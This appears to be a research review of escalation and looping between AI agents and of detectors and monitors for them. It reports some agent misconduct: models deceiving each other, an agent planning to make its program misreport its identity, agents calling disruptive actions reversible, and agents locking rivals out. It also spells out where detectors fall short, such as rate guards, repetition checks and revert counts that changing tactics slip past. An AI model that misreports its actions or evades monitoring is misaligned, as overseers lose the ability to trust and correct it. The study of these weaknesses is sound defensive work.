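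Later studies mostly report that models are cooperative. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 more inclined to cooperate than people. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tested four newer models and found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed. Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions, and Gemma cooperated 93% of the time with a fixed partner and 88% when partners changed. Phi cooperated less than either, at 28% with a fixed partner and 50% with changing ones.

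These averages are weak evidence of how well a model recovers from a mistake, because the fair-minded GPT players of 2023 would also have had an excellent average. A more cooperative model isn't always safer for its owner. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), by Payne and Alloui-Cros, collected nearly 32,000 decisions from tournaments. OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative even among hostile opponents, with catastrophic results for them. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative players and retaliated against defectors. A model that never retaliates can't sustain a cycle of retaliation, but it can lose badly to an opponent that doesn't reciprocate.

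*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) includes a small test in which an agent both retaliated and forgave. The agents chose amounts instead of simply cooperating or defecting, and a higher amount reduced the other side's profit. When the experimenters suddenly raised the opponent's amount to 5.625, the agent retaliated with 5.0. When they then lowered the opponent's amount to 2.5 as a kind of apology, the agent returned to the cooperative level of 3.75. Measured from that level, the provocation was 1.875 and the reply was 1.25, or two thirds as large. If two agents both responded like this, *ab* would be about 0.44 and the dispute would fade quickly. One scripted provocation is far too little to establish a model's usual response, but the test could be repeated with other models and larger provocations. Cooperation in the study also declined as the end of the game approached,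 which fits the effect of deadlines on GPT-5.2 in Payne's simulated nuclear crises.

The random accidents in those crises could also lead the models to misread each other. When an accident made a model's action more aggressive, only that model could tell it was an accident. Its opponent saw just the action. Payne quotes one model whose opponent's words and actions didn't match. The model considered deception and poor impulse control as explanations and concluded that "we should assume the former". A model that reasons this way would probably mistake an accident for a deliberate attack.

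The models in that game had reason to be suspicious, because they often deceived each other. The software also made forgiveness harder, because it let the memory of most past moves fade but kept major betrayals prominent however old they were. An accident that looked like a betrayal could therefore influence a model for the rest of the game. Memory may also matter more generally. *The Memory Curse* (2026), in which agents saw between 0 and 80 past rounds, links longer recall to less cooperative intentions.

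There is still little evidence on forgiveness in current models. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) says trust is hard to restore after a betrayal, for language models as for people, but the language model studies it cites are from 2023 and 2024. The prisoner's dilemma also can't show whether defections become more intense, since a player has only one way to defect. Measuring that requires either real tools or a game with many levels of force, such as Payne's.

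### What an interruption can change

Pausing the exchange doesn't by itself change either mechanism. Two tit-for-tat players taking turns defecting will continue from the same point after a pause of any length, because each still copies the other's last move. But a pause does give someone time to change how strongly the agents respond, the state they are responding to, or what each party believes.

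Weakening the agents' responses counters escalation, and weakening one side's may be enough, which matters when the agents have different owners and only one owner is willing to help. With bordeebook's markup unchanged, the spiral would have died out if profnath had set its price below about 79% of bordeebook's. With profnath's rule unchanged, bordeebook would have needed a markup of less than 0.2%. A harness could have a similar effect by removing an agent's most forceful options, such as the ability to disable another agent's account.

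The Amazon spiral ended on 19 April, when profnath's price fell to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. That was again 1.27059 times profnath's price, so bordeebook's rule was apparently still running. If profnath's rule had been running too, the price would have taken about 51 rounds to climb back to its peak. At one round a day, that would take seven weeks, and someone would probably notice. Software agents that complete a round every minute would get there in under an hour. For two tit-for-tat players, by contrast, one round in which both cooperate restores cooperation until the next mistake.

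Changing agents' beliefs can help only if they act on those beliefs. Telling bordeebook's program that profnath meant no harm would have achieved nothing. Language models can use such information, and in the migration experiment many truces began when the agents worked out that the others simply had conflicting instructions. But it is hard to get an agent to believe an opponent's explanation when the opponent would also have a reason to lie. A record kept by the harness, which neither agent can edit, would be better evidence of an accident than an apology.

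## How are loops between agents detected, and are fixed limits enough?

Fixed limits on turns, time or money will end a loop if they apply to the whole loop, but they don't distinguish a stuck agent from a busy one. Repetition detectors can act sooner, and they work well on an agent that keeps making the same call. Subtler loops are harder to catch. In a test on 1,575 runs of one application, the best method caught about 49 of 57 bad cycles and raised about 30 false alarms. The evidence in this section comes from AI agents, but most were stuck on a task rather than in conflict with each other. Agents that fight and change tactics each round could escape most of these detectors.

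### Limits on turns, time and money

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a library of ready-made parts, and most frameworks can cap the number of steps. *When Agents Do Not Stop* lists several of these caps. LangChain and CrewAI limit an agent's iterations, LangGraph limits the steps in a workflow, and OpenAI's Agents SDK stops a run with an error once it passes its maximum number of turns. Developers can also set timeouts, retry limits and budgets.

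OpenClaw, a harness that connects agents to chat services such as Slack and Telegram, limits exchanges between agents. After one agent messages another directly, the two can then alternate for up to 5 turns by default, according to OpenClaw's *session tool* page, and the owner can set this limit anywhere from 0 to 20. For agents that share a group thread, OpenClaw's *Bot loop protection* gives a limit of 4 rounds and 32 turns for each incoming message. OpenClaw's *Configuration* page also includes a time limit for sub-agents (helpers that an agent starts for part of a job), but it is off by default.

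OpenClaw has a separate guard for bots that meet on a chat service. If two bots exchange more than 20 messages within 60 seconds, it ignores their messages to each other for the next 60 seconds. This limits how fast the bots can talk but not how long. Two bots that together send 19 messages a minute could send more than 27,000 a day without triggering the guard. The long conversation between Ash and Flux in *Agents of Chaos* would very likely not have triggered it either. Even if all 60,000 tokens fell within one hour, the agents would have reached 20 messages a minute only if their messages averaged about 50 tokens. Their messages were probably longer, since they were sharing their thoughts and asking each other questions.

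The guard also has to identify both bots. On Telegram, a message that a bot posts in a channel's name doesn't show which bot sent it, so the guard doesn't cover two bots that post only this way. And because the guard counts messages for each pair, three bots that answer one another in a ring would spread their messages over three counts.

Stricter settings would shorten a loop, but these limits restrict messages and minutes regardless of how much damage the agents do. For example, an agent could delete another agent's files on its second turn without reaching a five-turn limit.

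### Finding missing limits in the code

A limit is useless if the developer leaves it out or attaches it to the wrong part of the program. IAL-Scan, the tool that *When Agents Do Not Stop* presents, looks for such gaps before anyone runs the program. It works in four steps:

1. It reads the Python code and records the loops, model calls, tool calls, stored messages, exits and limits.
2. It adds links that the framework creates out of sight. For example, a developer may register a tool in one file, and the framework may call it later although no line of the developer's code does so.
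3. It joins these records into a graph and finds the groups of steps that can lead back to themselves.
4. For each group, it works out what decides whether the program goes round again, and whether a limit applies to that decision.

In the fourth step, an exit doesn't count as a limit if the model controls it. In a project called Bisheng, one function keeps calling a model as long as each reply asks for another web search. Every round adds to the message history, so the next call costs more. The loop ends if the model answers without asking for a search, but nothing forces it to. Similarly, if the model in a virtual assistant from NVIDIA returns an empty reply, the program adds a message asking for real output and calls the model again, with no cap on attempts.

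The researchers ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 agent projects from GitHub. Its search of the code's structure found 340 possible failures in 264 projects. A language model, GPT-5.5, then discarded the ones that looked harmless, which left 74 alerts. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects, about 0.7% of those scanned. Fourteen of the failures were conversations between agents with no effective limit on turns. Uncapped retries (17) and uncapped tool calls (16) were slightly more common.

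All six false alarms came from limits that IAL-Scan failed to recognise, such as a framework's default of three iterations. The researchers also had a coding agent (Codex) and a plain language model search the 264 projects that contained candidates. They reviewed 239 places that only these two had flagged and found seven failures, some of them in conversations between agents. They didn't repeat this in the other 6,285 projects, so IAL-Scan could have missed more.

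Asking a model to look for the problem worked much less well than IAL-Scan's structural analysis. Codex found 50 of the 68 confirmed failures and the plain model found 23, both with far more false alarms than IAL-Scan. The comparison somewhat favours IAL-Scan, because Codex ran out of time or hit an error in 75 projects and the plain model read only part of the code.

The language model that filters IAL-Scan's candidates is also the tool's least reliable part. In three runs on the same 340 candidates, it kept 68, 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed failures. Without this filter, the tool keeps all 68 but adds 272 false alarms, which is a lot to read for someone surveying thousands of projects. A developer with one project would have little more than one candidate to read on average, so skipping the filter seems better.

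*When Agents Do Not Stop* recommends that frameworks set a default budget and apply it to the whole feedback path, including handoffs between agents. This would deal with loops inside one program. IAL-Scan doesn't look for loops that show only in what agents say or do, such as two agents exchanging valid messages without making progress. It also can't find a loop that no single program contains, such as the one in Anthropic's migration experiment.

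### Why a limit stops a loop late

Even a limit that covers the whole loop has to be high enough for the longest legitimate job, so agents can waste many steps before reaching it. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of agents on office work in simulated workspaces, includes two examples. GLM-5, running on OpenClaw, made the same faulty call 137 times and got the same error message each time before it wrote down a sensible plan. Claude Opus 4.6, running on Claude Code, made only empty calls from step 152 to step 178 of a 179-step run, the longest in the test.

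A limit of 200 steps would have stopped neither run. A limit of 100 would have shortened GLM-5's loop, but it would also have ended the Opus run 51 steps before the empty calls began. No single limit suits both runs, because the problem in each was repetition, not length.

### Counting repeated calls

The simplest detector compares each call with earlier ones. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes one that developers added after they saw agents repeatedly try to read a file that didn't exist. Their existing iteration limits were too coarse to catch the problem. Before a tool call runs, the harness turns the tool's name and arguments into a hash, a short code that is the same whenever the input is the same. It stores the hashes of the last 20 calls and checks whether the same one keeps appearing, which catches a stuck loop within three repetitions.

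Repeating a call can also be the right thing to do. A coding agent that edits a program, tests it and edits again will run the same test command every time. If each round takes five calls, the command appears four times in the last 20 calls. A detector that checks only the calls can't distinguish this from a loop.

Comparing the results as well solves this problem. *DeLoop* (2026) counts a step as a repeat only if the agent has made the same call before and received the same result. If *a*ₜ is the call at step *t*, *κ* is a function that removes differences in formatting, and *o*ₜ is the result, the signature of the step is

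*x*ₜ = (*κ*(*a*ₜ), *o*ₜ)

and step *t* is a repeat if *x*ₜ equals *x*ᵢ for some earlier step *i*. In one example, an agent has to count groups of online servers on a grid. It searches for an unvisited server, forgets to mark the server as visited, and searches again. It gets the same coordinates three times, so the second and third searches are repeats. The coding agent's tests wouldn't count as repeats if each edit changed the outcome. But an agent that checks on a long job and keeps getting the answer "still running" would count as looping, even if it can do nothing except wait.

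#### OpenClaw's thresholds

OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection*, a documentation page from July 2026, describes a detector that checks the last 30 tool calls. The harness issues a warning after 10 repeats of a call and blocks the loop after 20 if the results have also been identical. A final breaker, which covers all the detection rules together, trips at 30. When the harness compares the results of commands, it ignores details that always differ, such as running time.

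These thresholds suit an agent that mostly repeats a single call. An agent reaches 10 repeats only if at least a third of its last 30 calls are the same, and 20 only if at least two thirds are. But an agent might cycle through four calls: reinstalling its program, testing it, reading a log and checking what else is running. Each call would appear at most eight times in 30, so the agent could continue indefinitely without a warning.

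The staged detectors were also off by default. OpenClaw advised owners to turn them on for smaller models and said that flagship models rarely need them. *ClawsBench* found such loops in models at every level of capability. This is a reason for caution, although it doesn't show that the loops are common in the best models. If the detectors had been on, they would have blocked GLM-5's faulty call at about the 20th attempt.

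One guard did run by default. When a conversation grows too long for the model, OpenClaw compresses it and lets the agent continue. An agent that was in a loop may then start the same loop again, possibly with less evidence that it was stuck. For a few calls after each compression, the guard therefore ends the run if the same call returns the same result three times.

A different version of OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection*, apparently newer, describes a simpler design that is on by default. It compares each tool call only with the one before it and ignores the results. At the third identical call in a row, the harness adds an instruction for the model to change its approach. At the 20th, it ends the turn. This default would have cut GLM-5's loop short. However, it may also end the turn of an agent that is checking on a slow job, even though nothing is wrong. The design also can't detect an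 agent that alternates between two calls, because consecutive calls always differ.

### Spotting alternation between two agents

The staged version had a detector for alternation, which OpenClaw calls "ping-pong". It checks whether one agent is switching back and forth between two calls, not whether two agents are answering each other.

*CANDID* (2026), a system for agents that operate a computer through its screen, uses a more general pattern search. It reduces each action to a short description, so that two clicks in nearly the same place can count as the same action, and then looks for a cycle in a window of at least eight actions. This catches an agent that alternates between clicking two nearby points, or keeps scrolling and clicking. If the search finds a pattern, the software prompts the model with the task, the current screen and its recent actions to assess whether it is making progress.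 Recovery begins only if the model confirms the loop or recommends a change of strategy.

The same kind of search could cover two agents if each description also included the agent's name. For example, if agents A and B keep renaming the same function, merging their logs in time order and keeping only the changes to that function gives the pattern A, B, A, B, which a short program could find. The merged log is hard to get because each harness normally records only its own agent. A log kept by the shared system, such as the history of a codebase, avoids this problem if it records which agent made each change.

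*CANDID*'s second step would be riskier in a dispute, because it relies on the acting model to report whether it is making progress. An agent that suspects sabotage, as the agents in the migration experiment did at first, might well answer that it was making progress against an attacker. It would be safer to use a separate model that sees both sides' actions.

### Comparing wording and meaning

Exact comparison misses a repeated call if the agent rephrases it. A search for "cheap flights Oslo" and one for "Oslo flights cheap" have different hashes. *AgentLoop* (2026) compares wording instead. It groups the calls by tool, sorts their arguments and scores how similar the new set of calls is to the previous one. Part of the score is Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in both combined. These two searches have a Jaccard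 similarity of 1. A search for "low-cost air tickets to Oslo" means much the same, but it and the first search share only one of their seven distinct words, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.14. *AgentLoop* compares the results in a similar way.

Detectors can also look for whole sequences that roughly repeat. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) includes a detector for successive stretches of similar behaviour. It sends the agent a note that the pattern may mean repeated investigation, editing or validation "without enough progress". The caution is justified because two rounds of editing and testing look alike whether or not the program is improving.

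Software can compare the meaning of texts using an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers called a vector. Texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how close the directions are, and equals 1 when they are the same.

#### The IBM study

In *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications* (2025), George, Ray and colleagues at IBM Research tested comparisons of structure and of meaning on the same runs. They built a stock market assistant in which a supervisor agent works with a search agent and a stock agent. They gave it 525 questions under each of three sets of standing instructions, for a total of 1,575 runs. They labelled 57 runs as bad cycles, either because the run hit its recursion limit or because an agent kept producing information it already had. Runs with only an unnecessary step didn't count.

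They tried four methods:

- **Edge counts.** The software counts how often one step calls another and flags a run if any such link is unusually frequent for that run.
- **Call sequence.** The software puts the steps in order of time and flags a run if a series of three or more steps recurs unusually often.
- **Meaning.** The software flags a run if two steps that the same parent step started have outputs with a cosine similarity above 0.85.
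- **Call sequence plus meaning.** The software looks for a recurring series first and checks the meaning only if it finds one, with a threshold of 0.83.

In the table, precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of bad cycles that the method caught. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so it is high only if both are high.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Caught, of 57 | False alarms |
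|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge counts | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 25 | 525 |
| Call sequence | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 50 | about 115 |
| Meaning | 0.16 | 0.91 | 0.28 | 52 | 267 |
| Call sequence plus meaning | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.72 | about 49 | about 30 |

George and colleagues' abstract compares the combined method's score of 0.72 with 0.08 for structural analysis, but the lower score is for edge counts. The fairer comparison is with the call sequence, which the combined method builds on and which scored 0.45 by itself. The improvement is still large. Adding the check on meaning removed about 85 of roughly 115 false alarms and lost only about one real cycle.

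Used alone, each method failed for a different reason. Edge counts did badly because healthy runs also use some links very often. Comparing meaning did badly on share prices. When the stock agent fetched price histories to compare two companies, the embedding model gave the two long lists of dates and numbers nearly identical embeddings, even if the prices differed a great deal. This useful work therefore resembled an agent fetching the same data twice.

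The 0.72 is probably somewhat optimistic, because George and colleagues report each method at its best threshold and don't describe testing that threshold on separate runs. They also used a single application, in which the agents worked under one supervisor towards one answer. The bad cycles were wasteful, but the agents weren't competing or interfering with each other, so the study doesn't measure how well these methods detect conflict.

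### False alarms when bad cycles are rare

A detector's precision depends on how common bad cycles are. In the IBM study, they made up 3.6% of the runs. The share may be lower in a finished product, because one of the study's three sets of instructions was deliberately poor.

The combined method raised about 30 false alarms on 1,518 healthy runs, a rate of about 2%. If bad cycles were ten times rarer, but this rate and the recall stayed the same, it would take 15,750 runs to produce 57 bad cycles. The detector would still catch about 49 of them, but it would also raise about 310 false alarms on the healthy runs. About 49 of the 359 alarms would be correct, so precision would fall from 62% to about 14%. If bad cycles were a hundred times rarer than in the study, precision would fall below 2%.

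In general, if *p* is the share of runs with a bad cycle, *r* is the recall and *f* is the rate of false alarms on healthy runs, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

When loops are rare, a detector's false positive rate has to fall almost in proportion to their frequency to keep precision the same. There is no good estimate of how often loops occur among deployed agents, so an owner can't predict a detector's precision from published results, even if its published error rates hold on the owner's system.

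At 14% precision, about six healthy runs raise an alarm for every real cycle caught. The harm this does depends on how the harness responds. The owner may hardly notice if it only adds a note to the conversation, but if it halts the agents, six jobs stop for no reason. This favours a staged approach like OpenClaw's, which starts with a mild response and blocks only if the repetition continues.

A second check can also help. If it kept every real cycle and let through one false alarm in ten, precision would return to about 61%. But it must not make the same mistakes as the first check. An embedding model that fails to distinguish two price histories will probably fail again, whereas a program that compares the numbers would tell them apart.

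### Agents that change tactics

All of these detectors look for actions or outputs that resemble earlier ones. In an escalating cycle, the agents' moves often change, because each side looks for something stronger than it tried before. If an agent first overwrites a rival's program and later disables the rival's account, no hash repeats, the commands share few words, and their meanings differ. Only the outcome recurs, as control of the shared server passes back and forth.

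Exact comparison can miss escalation even if the agents never change their method. The two Amazon booksellers followed the same rules every day, but each price was new, so each update would have had a new hash. Comparing the wording would have shown that only the number changed, but it would also have flagged every ordinary seller that adjusts its prices daily.

A monitor can avoid this problem by recording the state of the disputed item instead of the agents' actions. For example, it can store a hash of a file's contents after each change. If the hash after the third change matches the hash after the first, the third change undid the second, whatever commands were used. This works when agents restore an exact version. If each agent improves its own version between rounds, no hash recurs, and the monitor needs a coarser record, such as whose version is live. That record shows that the agents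 keep replacing each other's versions, but not whether their methods are getting harsher.

Some detectors may even encourage the change of tactics. OpenClaw's note tells the model to change its approach, and the notes in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* suggest a different strategy. That is good advice for an agent that keeps trying to read a missing file. But if an agent's program keeps disappearing from a shared server, a different approach could mean locking the other agent out. Its log would then no longer show the repetition, so the detector would stop flagging the agent even though the conflict had become more serious.

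## How can a monitor tell that a conflict is getting worse?

A monitor can tell that a conflict is getting worse if it records who undid whose change, whether the disputed item has returned to an earlier state, and how hard each action is to reverse. Counting how often editors undo each other's work is a good way to find edit wars on Wikipedia. Software can predict whether a human conversation will turn hostile with about 71% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Researchers have built monitors for groups of AI agents but have tested them mainly on attacks. Apparently no one has published a test of a monitor on an escalating conflict between agents.

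### Counting mutual reverts

Wikipedia keeps every version of an article and records who saved it. Sumi, Yasseri and colleagues (2011), in *Edit wars in Wikipedia*, used these histories to find articles whose editors keep overriding each other. They count a revision as a revert if its text is identical to an earlier version. If revision *j* matches revision *i* − 1, the editor of *j* has reverted the editor of *i*, who made the first change after the restored version. *A practical approach to language complexity* (2012) describes how to find these matches by comparing revision hashes.

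Many reverts only repair vandalism, so their number is a poor guide to conflict. The uncontroversial article on Benjamin Franklin had 1,754 reverts, while the bitterly disputed "Israel and the apartheid analogy" had 1,155. Sumi and colleagues therefore look for mutual reverts, where two editors have each reverted the other. Their measure of controversy is

*M* = *E* × Σ min(*N*ᵈ, *N*ʳ)

Here *N*ʳ is the total number of edits the reverting editor has made to the article, and *N*ᵈ is the total for the editor whose work was reverted. The sum covers every pair of editors who have reverted each other, except the pair with the highest value. *E* is the number of editors who belong to at least one such pair. Using the smaller of the two totals gives little weight to disputes with vandals, who rarely make many edits before being banned.

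The table applies this to three agents that share a file.

| Step | Agent | Action | Text afterwards | Revert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | writes a version | a1 | |
| 2 | A | fixes a fault | a2 | |
| 3 | B | writes its own version | b1 | |
| 4 | A | restores its version | a2 | A reverts B |
| 5 | B | restores its version | b1 | B reverts A |
| 6 | C | writes its own version | c1 | |
| 7 | B | restores its version | b1 | B reverts C |
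| 8 | C | restores its version | c1 | C reverts B |

A and B each made three edits and C made two. The pair A–B therefore has a value of 3, and B–C has a value of 2. All three agents belong to a mutual pair, so *E* is 3. *M* leaves out the pair with the highest value, A–B, so *M* = 3 × 2 = 6.

To test the measure, Sumi and colleagues judged samples of 30 articles by hand. At a score of about 50, 27% of the articles were controversial, rising to 60% at 1,000 and 97% at 5,600. They also ranked articles in five languages and checked the top 30 in each. *M* was right for 95% of these articles, compared with 92% for a count of mutual reverts, 85% for all reverts and 61% for the number of edits. Counting mutual reverts is probably good enough for a first monitor. These figures don't show how many edit wars the measure misses.

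### Where the measure fails for agents

Two agents can fight indefinitely without raising *M* above zero, because the formula leaves out the top pair. Sumi and colleagues omitted it to exclude quarrels between only two people. A monitor for agents should include the top pair, which would raise the score in the example from 6 to 15.

Three agents in a conflict can also score zero. Suppose A, B and C take turns reinstalling their own versions, always in that order. When A reinstalls its version, it counts as reverting B, because B made the first change after the text that A restored. By the same rule, B reverts C and C reverts A. No two agents revert each other, so there are no mutual reverts however long this continues. A monitor can catch this pattern by also looking for rings of reverts.

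*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) proposes that each action declare what it reads, writes and assumes. If the harness checked these declarations, a monitor could record that agent A had overwritten agent B's work, even if the agents improved their versions between rounds and the resulting text was new.

*M* also never falls, so an old dispute keeps its high score after the agents settle it. The increase in *M* over the last few rounds is more useful. Sumi and colleagues suggested predicting edit wars from changes in *M*, but left this for later work.

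*M*'s most serious gap is that it doesn't measure force. If B disabled C's account after step 8, the file would stop changing and *M* would stay at 6, even though B had just taken the most forceful action in the conflict.

### A scale of severity

The amount of material an agent deletes is a poor measure of force. Sumi and colleagues criticise an earlier method that counted the words Wikipedia users deleted from each other. The method identified a major dispute in the article on podcasts because a vandal had pasted the text in many times and another user had removed the copies. Similarly, an agent that deletes a huge temporary folder may do less harm than one that changes a password.

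It makes more sense to rank actions by what it would take to undo them. The first four levels of one possible scale use actions like those in Anthropic's migration experiment, and the fifth adds permanent loss.

| Level | Action | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Replace another agent's version, keeping the old one | The other agent restores it |
| 2 | Stop another agent's program once | The other agent restarts it |
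| 3 | Run a program that keeps stopping it | The other agent finds and removes that program |
| 4 | Remove another agent's access | Someone with administrator rights restores it |
| 5 | Delete the only copy of another agent's work | Nobody can |

Agents that repeat level 1 are in livelock, while agents that go through levels 1, 1, 2 and 4 are escalating. A monitor can compare the highest level in the last three rounds with the highest level before that, so that one quiet round doesn't hide an escalation. It shouldn't average the levels, because level 4 isn't twice as severe as level 2. Payne's ladder of 30 actions for simulated nuclear crises is a more detailed scale of this kind.

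The monitor should assign an escalation level based on what the action did. *ClashBench* (2026), which tests what agents do when they need a resource that is already in use, found that some agents described disruptive actions as routine or reversible. Checking whether the affected agent can still log in is more reliable than accepting such a description.

### Forecasting hostile conversations

Researchers have studied whether a monitor can warn of a conflict in human conversations before it breaks out. In the Conversations Gone Awry task, software reads a discussion one comment at a time and must raise an alarm before anyone makes a personal attack. The software isn't given the discussion's length in advance, so after every comment it must either raise the alarm or wait.

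*Trouble on the Horizon* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) used 4,188 conversations between Wikipedia editors and 6,842 from Change My View, a debating forum on Reddit. Half of the Wikipedia conversations ended in an attack, and half of the Reddit ones ended in a comment that moderators removed as rude or hostile. The paper paired each of these with a civil conversation from the same talk page or Reddit post, so that the software couldn't tell the two apart just by recognising heated topics.

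The model first learned from unlabelled conversations how people reply to each other, and then learned to predict attacks. Its predictions were correct for 66.5% of the Wikipedia conversations and 63.4% of the Reddit ones. On Wikipedia, its correct warnings came an average of three comments before the attack, and more than half came at least three hours before it. On Reddit, they came an average of four comments before the attack, and more than half came at least two hours before it.

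Later language models do better, but not by much. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models on 19,578 Reddit conversations. The best, Gemma2 9B, was 71.0% accurate, compared with 62.8% for the 2019 model. Gemma2 9B gave its correct warnings an average of 3.9 comments ahead, but it also raised false alarms on 34.2% of the conversations that stayed civil.

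People raise fewer false alarms than models do. In *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026), nine volunteers played the task as a game. In the second round, they raised false alarms on 15.6% of civil conversations, compared with 36.2% for the best model on the same sample. Overall accuracy was similar, but the volunteers caught only 55.6% of the attacks. On average, they raised the alarm at a lower level of tension than the model did, so they weren't simply waiting for more tension. They seemed to hold back when they expected the conversation to recover.

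Kim and colleagues imitated this by having a language model write ten possible next replies at each tense moment. If at least eight were calm, the software waited for the next real comment. False alarms fell from 34.3% to 26.7% and accuracy stayed at 70.9%, but the share of attacks it caught fell from 76.1% to 68.4%. Raising the original model's alarm threshold would have achieved much of this. With a threshold chosen using the test answers, that model also had a 26.7% false alarm rate and caught 66.8% of attacks.

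None of this evidence comes from AI agents. An agent can lock another's account without writing anything rude, and three messages between agents may take seconds instead of hours. Waiting is also riskier with agents, because an agent's next action might be at level 4 or 5, while one more comment in an argument rarely does lasting damage. A monitor could reasonably wait to see whether the conflict settles while the agents can still undo each other's actions, and raise the alarm at once when they can't.

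### Graph-based monitors

A graph-based monitor represents a group of agents as points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). In He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SentinelAgent*, the nodes are agents and tools, and the edges are messages and tool calls. The monitor checks the graph in three ways:

- For each node, it checks whether the agent or tool is keeping to its role.
- For each edge, it checks whether the message or call contains something suspicious, such as a hidden instruction.
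- For each path, it compares the sequence of steps with a library of known attacks.

If a path looks suspicious, the monitor rechecks its nodes and edges with a stricter threshold. If it still finds nothing wrong, it refers the case to a person.

He and colleagues tried this on an email assistant and on Magentic-One, a team of general-purpose agents from Microsoft. In one attack on the assistant, an email contained instructions to forward a link to a malicious website. In the Magentic-One attack, a text file contained a script that sent private data to an outside server. The monitor detected the attacks, but He and colleagues report no error rates. They list feedback loops between agents as a risk but did not test one.

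According to *CatchBench* (2026), the published evaluations of three other graph-based monitors, G-Safeguard, GUARDIAN and SentinelAgent, also centre on attacks and on malicious or colluding agents. Conflict between agents that each follow legitimate instructions is a different problem. *SAIGuard* (2026), for example, includes a comparison method that relies on an abnormal agent differing from its neighbours. In the migration experiment, all three agents could be sabotaging one another, so none would stand out. G-Safeguard isolates the agents it identifies as harmful, which in a dispute would let another agent win.

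A graph could still be useful if its edges recorded who undid whose change. A mutual revert would appear as two edges in opposite directions, and the three agents reinstalling their versions in turn would form a ring. If each edge also had a severity level, the monitor could detect the cycle and track whether it was getting worse. None of the studies of these monitors tested this design.

### Tests on conflicts between AI agents

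The closest tests cover detecting single conflicts rather than escalation. *Aegis OS* (2026) describes coding agents that changed the same lines of a file at the same time. When they wrote directly to the shared file, the last agent's changes overwrote the others' without warning, and the system detected none of ten conflicts. When each agent worked on its own copy and the system compared the copies before merging them, it detected all ten.

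Comparing lines missed the conflict when one agent renamed a function while another added a call to it under the old name. Because the changes were on different lines, a standard merge combined them into a program that wouldn't compile. Building the program before accepting the changes caught the error in all ten trials. These checks can stop a clash before it becomes a cycle, but they don't show whether an existing conflict is getting worse.

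*CLASHarness* (2026) gives an agent contradictory claims from other agents and scores the agent's changes to the workspace. The software flags the contradiction to the agent beforehand, so the test measures whether an agent can resolve a known conflict but doesn't show whether a monitor can find one.

### Watching messages or watching state

Agents' messages can give a monitor advance warning of an action and help explain it. For example, some Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold contests, which a monitor that couldn't see their messages might have mistaken for another round of fighting. Messages are also the only evidence of a friendly loop in which the agents talk without changing anything.

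But agents don't always mention a conflict. The agents in *ClashBench* explicitly recognised one in 64.7% of runs under the default conditions, so a monitor that relied on their reasoning would have had no explicit sign of the conflict in about a third of runs. Agents that did recognise the conflict often interfered anyway. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) looked at a different kind of conflict, between an agent's memory and its task instructions, and found that agents told the user about it in only about one run in twenty.

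Shared state shows what the agents did, even if they never exchanged a message. *Consensus–Bayesian Anomaly Detection in Agentic Access Graphs* similarly monitors which users and agents access shared directories. But the monitor has to inspect the state itself. In Anthropic's experiment, one Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust program identify itself as the TypeScript version. A monitor that asked the program for its version would have got the wrong answer, but a hash of the program's files would have revealed the change.

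A monitor should therefore treat state as the main evidence of a conflict between agents and use messages to help explain it. This also keeps costs down, because software can compare hashes after every change and call a language model only when it finds a cycle. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) recommends a similar order for messages, with fast rules first, then slower analysis by a language model.

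### One monitor or one for each agent

A separate monitor for each agent can read that agent's instructions and reasoning without sharing them with other owners, and can keep working if another monitor fails. But it may see only that its own agent's program keeps disappearing. To Anderson's knowledge, all current monitoring protocols examine agents individually. He cites research showing that this fails when an attacker divides a harmful task among several agents.

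A single monitor can put both sides' actions in order, but it needs access to all of them, and an error by the monitor or a successful attack on it affects the whole group. He et al. assume that nobody has compromised their monitor. To limit what the monitor sees, each agent's harness could send it only the agent's changes to shared state, while the agent's private reasoning stays with its owner.

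### Which model should do the monitoring

Anderson argues that a monitor should always be a different model from the agents, ideally from a different family, because copies of a model can fail in the same way. When 30 of Anthropic's agents started a software project at the same time, 18 chose the same name for their branch of the code. If a model tends to mistake a conflicting instruction for sabotage, a monitor running the same model may make the same mistake.

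Using a monitor from the same model family as the agents has practical advantages. The owner already has access to the model and needn't send private logs to another company, and the model may be better at interpreting the reasoning of others in its family. Neither Anderson nor Anthropic reports comparing same-family and different-family monitors on conflicts between agents. When the monitor has to judge who is at fault, the risk that it shares the agents' errors seems to outweigh these advantages. That risk doesn't arise when software compares hashes or checks whether an account still works.

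Anderson also warns that agents trained against a monitor may learn to hide the behaviour it looks for, but developers can reduce the pressure to do so by keeping the monitor's verdicts out of training.

### Setting a threshold with few labelled cases

With enough labelled examples, developers can choose the threshold that gives the best results on them. Owners of agents rarely have enough examples, and even research on human conversations relies on a few datasets from Wikipedia and Reddit. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil also warn that half of the conversations in their data ended badly, while few do in practice, so a monitor in use would need a stricter threshold.

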